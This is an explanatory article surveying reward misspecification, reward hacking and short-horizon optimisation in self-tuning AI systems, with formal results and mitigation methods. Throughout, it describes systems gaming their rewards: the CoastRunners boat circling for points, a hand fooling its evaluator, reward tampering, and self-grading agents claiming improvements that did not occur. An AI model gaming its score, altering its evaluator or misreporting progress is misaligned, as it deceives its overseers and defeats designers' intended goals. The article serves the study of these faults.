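# Reward misspecification and short-sighted optimisation in self-tuning AI systems

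## Rewards, horizons and systems that adjust themselves

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the number an AI system tries to maximise and the result its designers want, large enough to change which behaviour scores best. Myopic (short-sighted) optimisation means choosing whatever scores best over a shorter period than the designers care about. Both faults occur in ordinary AI systems. They have wider effects in a self-tuning system, which changes some of its own components according to a measured score, because a flawed score then affects those components as well as the system's behaviour. The components may be numerical settings, program code, prompts, memory or even the judge that assigns the score.

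Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward.

### Reward, return and discount

At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The reward function, usually written R(s, a), assigns that number to action a in state s. The return is the sum of the rewards from the current step until the task ends. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions, and training adjusts the policy to make the return as large as possible.

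Some tasks never end, and then the sum can grow without limit. Designers therefore usually shrink each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ, a reward of 10 that arrives in 20 steps is worth 10 × γ²⁰ now, which is about 1.2 at γ = 0.9 and about 8.2 at γ = 0.99. If the agent could have a reward of 2 immediately instead, it does better to take the 2 at γ = 0.9 and to wait at γ = 0.99, even though the reward function and the world are the same in both cases. The switch happens at a γ of roughly 0.92.

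The horizon is how far ahead a choice's consequences count towards its score. A discount factor, γ, sets a gradual horizon by giving later rewards less weight. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual rule of thumb for its length, 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is about 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and about 100 when γ is 0.99.

A longer horizon isn't always better. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a small corridor where the only reward is 1 for entering the goal at one end. With a discount factor of γ = 0, which Murphy calls "completely myopic", moving towards the goal has value only from the cell next to it, and from further away neither direction has any value. With γ = 1, a step away from the goal can be worth as much as a step towards it, because the agent can still get there eventually and has no reason to hurry. With γ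 = 0.9, it takes the shortest path. Murphy concludes that the discount factor, like the reward function, is the designer's choice and has to reflect the behaviour the designer wants.

### The objective and its stand-in

The intended objective is what the designers want the system to achieve, whether or not anyone can measure it. The proxy reward is what the system actually maximises. The two differ for mundane reasons, often because measuring the intended objective would take too much time or money. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that cleans offices. Its intended objective might be how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody can supply that judgement for every training example, so the designers use something easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor.

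Reward hacking is raising the proxy reward without serving the intended objective. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes what is probably the best-known case, an agent trained on a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners. Human players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark on the assumption that the score would reflect finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, and more than a boat can score by completing the course normally.

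In that case, the learning algorithm worked as designed and found a high-scoring policy, but the score counted the wrong things.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collected around 60 such cases of specification gaming, another name for reward hacking, from existing lists and from contributors. In one, the task was to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and the reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block upside down. In another, a simulated hand hovered between the camera and an object, and the human evaluator believed that it had grasped the object. A simulated robot learning to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, because of a bug in the simulator. A collection like this shows that the behaviour takes many forms, but not how often it occurs per system trained, because it doesn't record how many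 systems were trained in total.

Krakovna and colleagues draw a conclusion from it that matters for everything that improves itself. Given a slightly wrong specification, a weak algorithm may miss the loophole and end up near the intended solution, while a strong one finds it. Getting the reward right therefore becomes more important as the optimiser gets better. They also concede that they have no objective way to separate a hack from a welcome surprise such as Move 37, the play by DeepMind's AlphaGo that astonished Go experts in its match against Lee Sedol. The label depends on knowing what the designer wanted. (Later work did turn the idea into a formal definition of a hackable reward.)

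Economists had met the same problem decades earlier. In 1975, Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern made it widely known. In an office, a designer might notice that a robot that cleans well also uses a lot of bleach. If the designer then rewards the robot for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain, as Amodei and colleagues point out.

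Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. The mildest is noise. If the measure is M = G + noise, where G is the goal, then picking the cases with the highest M favours lucky cases as well as good ones. When goal and noise are independent, normally distributed around zero and equally spread out, the expected goal is half the measured score, so a case that scores 4 is worth 2 on average. A higher score still means a better case on average. The other three mechanisms can do more damage. Extreme scores may lie in a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds, acting on the measure may break the causal link that made it informative, or another party with different goals may game it.

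How much harm comes from optimising a proxy depends on the gap between the measure and the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it harms the goal. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the gap's distribution, which describes how likely very large discrepancies are. Long tails favour the harmful outcome. The force of Goodhart's law therefore varies from case to case, and it is an overstatement to say that every proxy fails under pressure.

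### Inner and outer loops

OpenAI's researchers chose the training setup for the boat agent. In a self-tuning system, a second process, called the outer loop, makes some of those choices. It changes how the inner loop works, and the inner loop does the task or learns to do it. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this pattern in systems that learn how to learn. The system draws a task, runs the inner loop on it, then adjusts the inner loop so that it produces better policies.

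A system from DeepMind makes the mechanism concrete. Zahavy, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm*, start from an agent whose network weights are θ and whose adjustable settings are η. The settings include the discount factor and the relative weight of each term in the training loss (a loss is a score that training tries to lower). One round has two steps. First the system holds η fixed and moves θ a little way downhill on the inner loss:

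θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ∇L_inner(θₜ; ηₜ)

Here ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the formula leaves out step sizes. The new weights depend on which settings were in force, so the system can work out how a small change in η would have changed them. It then moves η in the direction that would have left those weights with a lower outer loss:

ηₜ₊₁ = ηₜ − ∇L_outer(θₜ₊₁(ηₜ))

The rounds repeat throughout a single training run. The method works well by ordinary standards. The fullest version, which also created its own auxiliary tasks, raised the median score across 57 Atari games from 243 to 364 per cent of human level. Performance improved as the system tuned more of its settings.

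Two details of this design matter for self-tuning in general. First, the inner loss changes with η, but people fix the outer loss, which has its own discount factor (0.995 for the Atari games). The outer loop can therefore correct a bad inner setting, but nothing inside the system can correct a bad outer loss. Second, the system uses the outer loss to evaluate η after only one update of the weights.

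### What a self-tuning system may adjust

Outer loops don't need gradients. In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) write the general case as Π′ = f(Π, τ, r). The rule f takes the current system Π, a record τ of what it did and the feedback r, and returns a changed system Π′. They want the rule that gives the highest total performance over a sequence of tasks, so a change that lowers the next score can still be right if it raises later scores by more. Performance here is again something measured, so the gap between proxy and objective remains.

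The parts that f may change range from the trivial to the alarming:

- Numerical settings are the simplest case. The system of Zahavy and colleagues moves its own discount factor up and down.
- A system may set the rewards of its parts. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of agents built from smaller sub-policies, describes a design in which the outer loop writes the reward function that each sub-policy then learns to satisfy. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which rated its own rules of thumb, is a much older relative.
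- Code is open to the same treatment. AlphaEvolve, in the summary that *CoEvolve* (2026) gives, improves algorithms step by step through direct edits to their code, and EvoPrompt breeds better prompts. Where the edited code is part of the system doing the editing, the change is a self-modification, a term that also covers changes to a system's own policy or reward function.
- Some agents refine their own weights. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) lists this as one of four main directions in the field: the agent generates data and then trains on it, often by reinforcement learning.
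- Finally there is the evaluator, which is whatever assigns the score: a test suite, a benchmark, a learned model or a person. A language model that marks its own answers and then trains on the marks has changed its marker as well as its answers.

Changing the evaluator is different in kind from the other changes a self-tuning system can make. With an outside evaluator, a score of 80 today and 90 tomorrow are at least measured by the same standard. If the system can change that standard, the rise may reflect better work or more lenient marking, and the score alone is not enough to distinguish them. Held-out tests address this problem by keeping their results from the component being optimised.

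### Three faults that look alike

When a system's score rises but its results get worse, the designers may have measured the wrong quantity or measured the right one too early, or the system may have altered the measurement. People often call all three problems "a bad reward", but they need different repairs.

Bleach consumption and the boat-race score are the wrong quantities to reward, and the fix is to measure something closer to the objective. A longer horizon only makes the boat's circling in the lagoon look better, because the boat keeps scoring points for as long as it circles.

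Suppose an office rewards its cleaning robot for the condition of the floor, which is what the office cares about, and an inspector checks the floor ten minutes after each clean. A harsh solvent scores higher than mild soap, but a month later the solvent has stripped the varnish, and the same inspector using the same checklist would rank the soap higher. The reward measured the right quantity too early. Discounting can produce the same error even if the floor is inspected again a month later, because at γ = 0.9 per day, a reward 30 days away keeps about 4 per cent of its value. Formally, "the floor after ten minutes" is another wrong quantity, but a separate name for this error is useful because the repair is to wait, or to give late rewards more weight, and both take time or make learning harder.

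A system can alter the measurement of its performance because every reward has to exist somewhere physical. Amodei and colleagues note that even a board game's score comes from a sensor or a set of transistors, which an agent with enough reach could tamper with. Krakovna and colleagues call this reward tampering and treat preventing it as a separate challenge. In their subtler example, a navigation system judged by its users' preferences changes those preferences by nudging users towards destinations that are easier to reach. Manheim and Garrabrant give the human example of a teacher who changes pupils' grades, which then no longer measure learning. Choosing a better quantity or measuring it later doesn't solve the problem, because the tampered measurement will still be too high, so a fix has to protect the evaluator itself.

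These categories sometimes overlap. Amodei and colleagues treat tampering as one variety of reward hacking, so "reward hacking" covers more in some papers than in others. Their example of a cleaning robot that disables its own vision because it is rewarded for seeing no mess fits two categories. "No mess in view" was a poor quantity to reward, and the robot also interfered with the instrument that measured it. In a self-tuning system, one fault can lead to another. An outer loop that scores a change too early may keep it even though it happens to weaken the evaluator, and later scores from that evaluator will not expose the mistake.

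## Reward misspecification and how to limit it

To define reward hacking formally, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compared reward functions instead of judging behaviour. They suppose that some reward function, the true reward, expresses the intended objective exactly, even if nobody can write it down. Let J_proxy(π) be the expected return of policy π under the proxy reward, and J_true(π) its expected return under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

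J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises it while lowering the intended objective. If no such change exists, the proxy is unhackable, and an optimiser can raise it without ever lowering the intended objective.

Suppose only three policies are available, with proxy returns of 1, 2 and 3 and true returns of 1, 2 and 0. Moving from the second policy to the third raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, so the pair of reward functions is hackable. If the third policy is unavailable, the pair is unhackable, because both functions rank the remaining policies the same way.

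This dependence on the set of policies matters for self-tuning because an outer loop that rewrites code, adds a tool or enlarges a network usually makes new policies available. Adding policies can make an unhackable pair hackable, but it cannot make a hackable pair unhackable, because the two policies that make it hackable remain in the set. A reward that passed every test on the original system may therefore fail on the tuned one, even though the reward itself has not changed.

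### How rare unhackable proxies are

A proxy that leaves out only minor things can still be unsafe, because the omissions can add up. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. In this example, omissions are harmless only if the omitted rooms are together worth no more than any single room the proxy counts. Rounding can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, together worth 2.5, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

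In that example, the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Their main theorem concerns policies that can also mix actions with any probability, for which safe simplification is no longer possible. It assumes an environment with finitely many states and actions, at least two actions, and no unreachable states. The policies are stationary, so the action probabilities depend only on the current state. The theorem states that if the set of policies contains an open set, any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on that set of policies are equivalent on it.

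On the set of all stochastic stationary policies, a proxy reward is unhackable only if either the proxy or the true reward is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return, or if the two are equivalent, meaning that they rank the policies in the same order. This is because the set contains an open set, which includes, around each of its policies, every policy whose action probabilities differ by a small enough amount.

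A policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times the discounted number of visits, so it is linear in the visit counts. Within an open set of policies, a small change in policy can shift the visit counts in any feasible direction. Let p and t be the directions in which the proxy return and the true return rise fastest, each scaled to length 1, and let θ be the angle between them. A small step along p − t changes the proxy return in proportion to 1 − cos θ and the true return in proportion to cos θ − 1. Unless θ is zero, this step raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If θ is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

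Restricting the system to good policies doesn't help, because Skalse and colleagues show that the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best proxy score contains an open set. The set of nearly deterministic policies does too.

Reward hacking is easier to avoid when the set of policies is finite. For any reward function and nearly any finite set of policies, there is another reward function that is nontrivial, not equivalent to the first, and unhackable with respect to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, which is that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one straight line. An outer loop that picks among twenty fixed prompts falls under this finite case, while one that trains network weights is usually closer to the harder case. Even in the finite case, the theorem guarantees only that an unhackable proxy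 exists, so the designer's own proxy may still be hackable.

Skalse and colleagues stress that a proxy being hackable is far from a guarantee that training will lead to hacking. Their definition also includes harmless cases. A dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if some policy solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty, but no dishwashing robot will find that policy. The theorem rules out a proxy that is both simpler than the objective and safe under unlimited search, but it doesn't establish how often real training leads to hacking.

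A related problem affects self-tuning systems that try out changes in a simulation. Even with a perfect reward, such a system could adopt a harmful change because its simulator is slightly wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* keeps the reward fixed and compares two models of how the world responds to actions. The pair is exploitable if one model ranks a policy above another while the second model, which represents reality, ranks them the other way round. On large sets of policies this is again essentially unavoidable, and here even finite sets offer no general guarantee. The paper also gives a limit on the planning horizon within which any such reversal stays below a chosen size.

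### Sudden drops in true reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulated environments: road traffic, pandemic policy (based on data from Austin, Texas), insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and scored the agents on a true reward that the researchers had also written.

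"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" sorts faults in proxy rewards into three kinds. Misweighting means the proxy includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance, such as too small a penalty for hard acceleration. An ontological error uses one concept in place of another, such as average speed instead of commute time. A scope error measures the right thing over too small an area, as when a city monitors speeds only on the highway and congestion moves to the side streets.

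Then they made the agents more capable, mostly by enlarging the networks by two to four orders of magnitude. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, suddenly in four of them. The clearest case is a highway merge where the proxy was average speed. Small networks learned to merge their cars by slowing the others slightly. Larger ones stopped their own cars on the on-ramp, so that the far more numerous cars on the highway never had to brake. This raised the average speed, but it also lengthened the average commute because passengers in the stopped cars were stuck. In the pandemic simulation, larger networks tightened restrictions before the public could see signs of infection. That kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low, but it caused political damage that the proxy did not measure.

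Increasing other forms of capability had similar effects. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward roughly unchanged. In Riverraid, training on a proxy that undervalued smooth movement raised the true reward at first, then lowered it as training continued.

In most of the environments, agents hacked the proxy even though it was positively, and often strongly, correlated with the true reward. Only the average-speed proxy at the merge had a negative correlation. A designer who checks that the two measures are correlated in early versions of a system therefore learns fairly little about later versions.

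Pan and colleagues also tested whether monitoring could catch the bad policies. Each detector measured how much a new policy's choice of actions differed from a trusted policy's. Every detector did poorly on at least one of five tasks, where it ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The tasks were small, with 10 to 23 policies each, and one author labelled the policies.

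The researchers picked the proxies, so five out of nine isn't a failure rate for AI systems in general. One of the five, the insulin case, is also open to dispute. The proxy was the patient's health risk, and the true reward was the cost of treatment from the viewpoint of a patient who can't afford the safest plan. Larger networks gave more insulin and lowered the risk, which many doctors would call a success. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reused the simulator but made cost the proxy and health the true reward. Its agents hacked that version too, and the paper also reproduced the failures in traffic and pandemic control.

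More capable models have not always exploited a misspecified reward more. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same learned reward. The larger model performed better at the start and improved less with training, but it did not exploit the reward more. With only two sizes compared, this is weak evidence against a general trend. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) reports a clearer failure in a newer setting, where language-model agents grade their own work. In its pilot experiment, the agent reported an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56 per cent of them brought none.

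For self-tuning, sudden drops matter more than the average. An outer loop that accepts small upgrades because earlier ones went well is extrapolating a trend. In the traffic-merge example, the trend looked fine until the cars stopped.

### Hints that cancel out

One group of remedies changes the reward itself. The simplest addresses a fault that reward shaping can introduce. An agent rewarded only at a distant goal learns slowly, so designers shape the reward by adding smaller rewards along the way. The agent may then pursue these instead of the goal. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides cite an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and didn't punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

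Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of hint without this flaw, which they published in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. On a move from s to s′, the agent receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An ordinary bonus pays the agent for being in a good state. This one pays for getting to a better state and charges for leaving it, so a circle earns nothing overall. To see why, add up the extra rewards along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, discounting each by its delay:

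[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each later potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. With γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the last term shrinks to zero. The total then depends only on the starting state, which the agent's policy can't affect, so the hints shift every policy's return by the same amount and leave the policies' order unchanged. If γ equals 1, the proof also requires the task to end in a state with potential zero. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the reward, any other kind of addition can make an inferior policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

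The cancellation depends on the γ in the hint being the γ that the agent uses. In a self-tuning system it may not be. DeepMind's self-tuning actor-critic, for example, moves its own discount factor during training. Suppose a designer builds the hints for γ = 0.9 and the system later retunes its discount to 0.99. The potential of s₁ now enters with a weight of 0.9 on arrival and −0.99 on departure, and the same mismatch recurs at each later step. The sum becomes

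−Φ(s₀) − 0.09 × [Φ(s₁) + 0.99Φ(s₂) + 0.99²Φ(s₃) + …]

The agent now receives a penalty of 0.09 times the potential at every state after the first, which is enough to reverse a decision. Suppose a job gives a reward of 0.5 per step in states with a potential of 10, while idling gives no reward in states with a potential of zero. Under the original discount, the agent prefers the job. After the retuning, each step of the job carries a penalty of about 0.9, so the agent prefers idling. Changing the discount in the other direction, from 0.99 to 0.9, turns the penalty into a bonus for staying in high-potential states, which is close to the problem of the bicycle riding in circles.

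The obvious repair is to recompute the hints whenever the discount changes. A system that rewrites the potentials needs the same care, because the terms cancel only if the potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state equals the one added when it arrived. A result by Wiewiora (2011) suggests that putting the designer's knowledge into the agent's initial value estimates is more robust, since the reward then contains no discount factor that could become outdated. For several standard algorithms, an agent whose initial estimates include the potentials makes the same updates without hints as an agent with potential-based hints.

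Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy of the original reward, whichever version the designer uses. If the original reward gives points for hitting targets in a lagoon when the designer wanted the agent to finish the race, the shaped reward has the same flaw.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to deal with errors in the base reward. The idea is that a designer writes a reward with particular situations in mind, so the system should treat it as evidence about what the designer wants in those situations, and as very little evidence about anything else.

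The formal version is a piece of Bayesian inference. The system assumes that a designer whose true reward has weights w* would choose the proxy w̃ with a probability that grows with the results the proxy gives in the training environment:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × expected true return of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training)

The number β represents how competent the system assumes the designer is. The system works backwards with Bayes' rule to assign a probability to every candidate true reward.

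Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example of a robot that crosses a grid of dirt and grass to reach a target. Its designer never thought about lava, and the training map contains none. Suppose the candidate values for stepping on lava are −10, 0 and +10. All three lead to the same behaviour on the training map, so the written reward provides no evidence about which is right, and the system's beliefs about lava don't change. If it started with equal probabilities and planned by the average on a map with lava, it would treat lava as worth zero and might walk into it. The researchers therefore have it plan for the worst plausible reward, which leads it to avoid the lava.

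In simulation, on test maps that were 5 per cent lava, this robot entered lava much less often than one that optimised the proxy reward as written. This held even when no single sensor reading marked lava and the terrain appeared only as patterns across 50 numbers. The method worked less well when a classifier first sorted the terrain into known types, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, which left less information for the inference.

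As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit, the same caution that protects the robot from lava also keeps it away from an unfamiliar pot of gold. This is a serious drawback for a system meant to find improvements nobody anticipated. The method also needs a list of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true one. Their experiments used rewards that are weighted sums of features, and the system had to solve a planning problem as part of the inference, which takes a lot of computation outside a small grid.

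Two follow-ups make the designer's job easier without removing these assumptions. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate proxy for each environment and combines them into one estimate. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on the same inference. Its summary of the original lists what the system has to know in advance: the proxy, the alternatives the designer could have written, and how the agent behaves under each of them.

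Self-tuning undermines the last item on that list. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) traces some misspecified rewards to designers' mistaken beliefs about the agent, and such mistakes are more likely when the agent has rewritten itself since the designer wrote the reward. The system can still soundly infer what the designer wanted if it keeps a record of the agent the designer had in mind. If it uses its present self instead, it will wrongly assume that the designer foresaw abilities that didn't exist yet.

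Newer methods assume that the written reward needs correcting. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired proxy is unhackable, as Skalse and colleagues define the term. However, the proof only compares a reference policy with the best policy under the repaired proxy. The guarantee does not cover a half-trained policy between them, or one that becomes reachable in a later round of tuning.

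*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) weakens learning updates where the proxy reward is likely to be far from the true reward. It measures misalignment by the average gap between the two, which can be misleading. Adding 5 to every reward in an endless task creates a large gap without changing which policy is best, while a small gap in the rewards that distinguish two policies can reverse their ranking.

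### Limits on departure from a reference policy

The most widely used remedy keeps the proxy but limits how far the system may go in pursuing it. This is standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of a language model's responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Designers usually subtract from that score a penalty for moving away from the language model as it was before this training. They measure this change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every response the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge.

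In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured what happens as that distance grows. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used those labels to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised a language model for a high proxy score and scored its responses with the large model, which they called the gold reward model. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing.

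With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score. One was for best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and the other for reinforcement learning:

Best-of-n: R = d(a − bd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the first formula becomes R = d − 0.1d². Its slope is 1 − 0.2d, which reaches zero at d = 5, where the gold score peaks at 2.5. At d = 10 the score is back to zero, and further optimisation leaves the system worse than when it started. The proxy score alone would not reveal this decline.

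These round numbers are for illustration and lie well outside the measured range. A d of 5 means a KL divergence of 25, which best-of-n reaches only by choosing among roughly 200 billion responses. The experiments went up to 60,000 responses, a divergence of about 10. The formula fit the results well in that range, even though the researchers had fixed its form after seeing results only up to 1,000 responses. The constants also don't carry over between methods. With the same a and b, the formula for reinforcement learning peaks at a d of about 8,100. Reinforcement learning moves the model much further for the same amount of optimisation, so a distance limit that is strict for one method may be loose for the other.

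Larger reward models and more training data both reduced the damage. The KL penalty only stopped the model earlier on the same curve and did not improve the gold score at any given distance, though the researchers warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

Later work extended the curve to training methods that learn directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. The paper also tried correcting for the known tendency to reward long answers. This changed the trade-off between distance and quality but didn't stop the decline, and may have made it worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) offers a simple model of why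 such flaws grow with more optimisation. It treats the learned reward as a weighted sum of true acceptability and some irrelevant feature. If each has half the weight, a response with acceptability 0.5 that has the feature in full scores 0.75, while one with acceptability 0.9 that lacks it scores 0.45. The system favours the first response more strongly as it optimises harder.

### Counting where the system goes

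Limiting how far each action departs from a reference policy can fail to prevent harm that builds up over many steps. In the insulin simulator, an agent that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy at every decision, yet the patient's glucose still drifts far out of the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore limit the change in the policy's occupancy, meaning how often it visits each combination of state and action.

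They also replaced the definition of hacking. Unhackability in the strict sense is too much to ask of a practical proxy, so they ask only that the proxy correlate with the true reward, with a coefficient r above zero, on the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Hacking then means ending up with less true reward than the reference policy earns. With g as the gain in proxy reward over the reference, and both gains measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, they proved that

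true gain ≥ (1/r) × (g − √((1 − r²)χ²))

Chi-squared (χ²) measures the change in occupancy. With r = 0.8, g = 1 and χ² = 1, the true reward has risen by at least 0.5. If the system gets the same proxy gain with a larger change in occupancy, χ² = 4, the bound drops to −0.25 and no longer rules out a fall in the true reward.

They prefer χ² to the KL divergence because it increases more when a new policy spends time in states the reference policy rarely visited. Suppose the new policy spends 10 per cent of its time in a state where the reference policy spent 0.1 per cent. That state adds about 10 to χ² and less than 0.5 to the KL divergence.

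The table gives the true reward that Laidlaw and colleagues measured in five environments, using χ² for both kinds of limit. Higher values are better, and those for traffic and insulin are in thousands. The tomato environment is a small grid where the proxy also rewards a watering robot for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the plants look watered.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no limit | Limit on actions | Limit on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
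|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as for actions | not run |

The occupancy limit prevented the collapse in every setting. It also achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement from training on the true reward in traffic and insulin dosing, but only about 11 per cent in the pandemic simulation. Staying near a mediocre reference policy is safe but sometimes brings little improvement. The two kinds of limit are the same for chatbots that give a single reply, but differ once a model acts over many steps. The last row has an empty cell because the researchers didn't train on the "true" reward model, having found that enough optimisation could hack it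 as well.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, tested this method harder and found two weaknesses. First, the algorithm estimates occupancy with an auxiliary network, which had been trained too little, so the "limited" policies still visited states that the reference policy never reached. Training the network longer reduced these visits considerably. Second, Laidlaw and colleagues had chosen the strength of the limit using the true reward, which a designer can't do in practice.

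Their alternative trains the policy against the worst reward function that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. The resulting guarantee is tighter:

true gain ≥ r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

With the numbers used above, the new bound guarantees a gain of 0.8 at χ² = 1, where the older bound gave 0.5. At χ² = 4 the two bounds nearly agree, at −0.24 and −0.25, so the new bound helps most when the system has stayed close to the reference policy. In experiments, the new policies had better worst-case returns and remained competitive on the true reward. In the RLHF environment, the popular defence of averaging over several reward models improved only a little on the reference policy.

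Liu and colleagues still have to assume a value for the correlation, and they concede that there is no principled way to choose it. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. A variant that assumes the true reward is built from known features did best when that assumption was right, but lost its advantage when the true reward depended on something the designers had left out.

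Both guarantees also require that the new policy never do anything the reference policy never does. A self-tuning system that writes itself a new tool breaks this condition the first time it uses the tool, which makes χ² infinite.

The reference can be updated so that each round of tuning is measured from the latest accepted version, but this gives up most of the protection. On the curve R = d − 0.1d², suppose each round moves the system a distance of 1 from its predecessor, which is within the limit, and the distances add up. The first five rounds raise the true score to 2.5, and the next five bring it back to zero.

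Fresh human judgements can slow the decline. Gao and colleagues calculated that retraining the reward model at each of k stages would add b × d × log k to the final score under reinforcement learning. They assumed, but didn't test, that the constants stay the same from stage to stage. A fixed reference is safer than a moving one, but it penalises the new behaviour that self-tuning is supposed to discover.

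## Tuning for the next measurement instead of the final result

A self-tuning system can optimise exactly the right quantity and still end up with a bad result, because it reads that quantity too early. Suppose a training run lasts T steps and the designers care about performance at the end. Let J_h(λ) be the performance measured after h steps when the system uses settings λ. Myopic optimisation means choosing λ to make J_H as high as possible for some H smaller than T. This does no harm if the early and late measurements rank the settings in the same order. It goes wrong when there are settings λ and λ′ with

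J_H(λ′) > J_H(λ) and J_T(λ′) < J_T(λ)

Skalse and colleagues define a hackable reward by the same pair of inequalities. Here the proxy is the true measure itself, taken too soon.

### Discounts, windows and greedy steps

Different kinds of short-sightedness lead to different failures. For example, a change might lose 3 points immediately and then earn 1 point at every later step.

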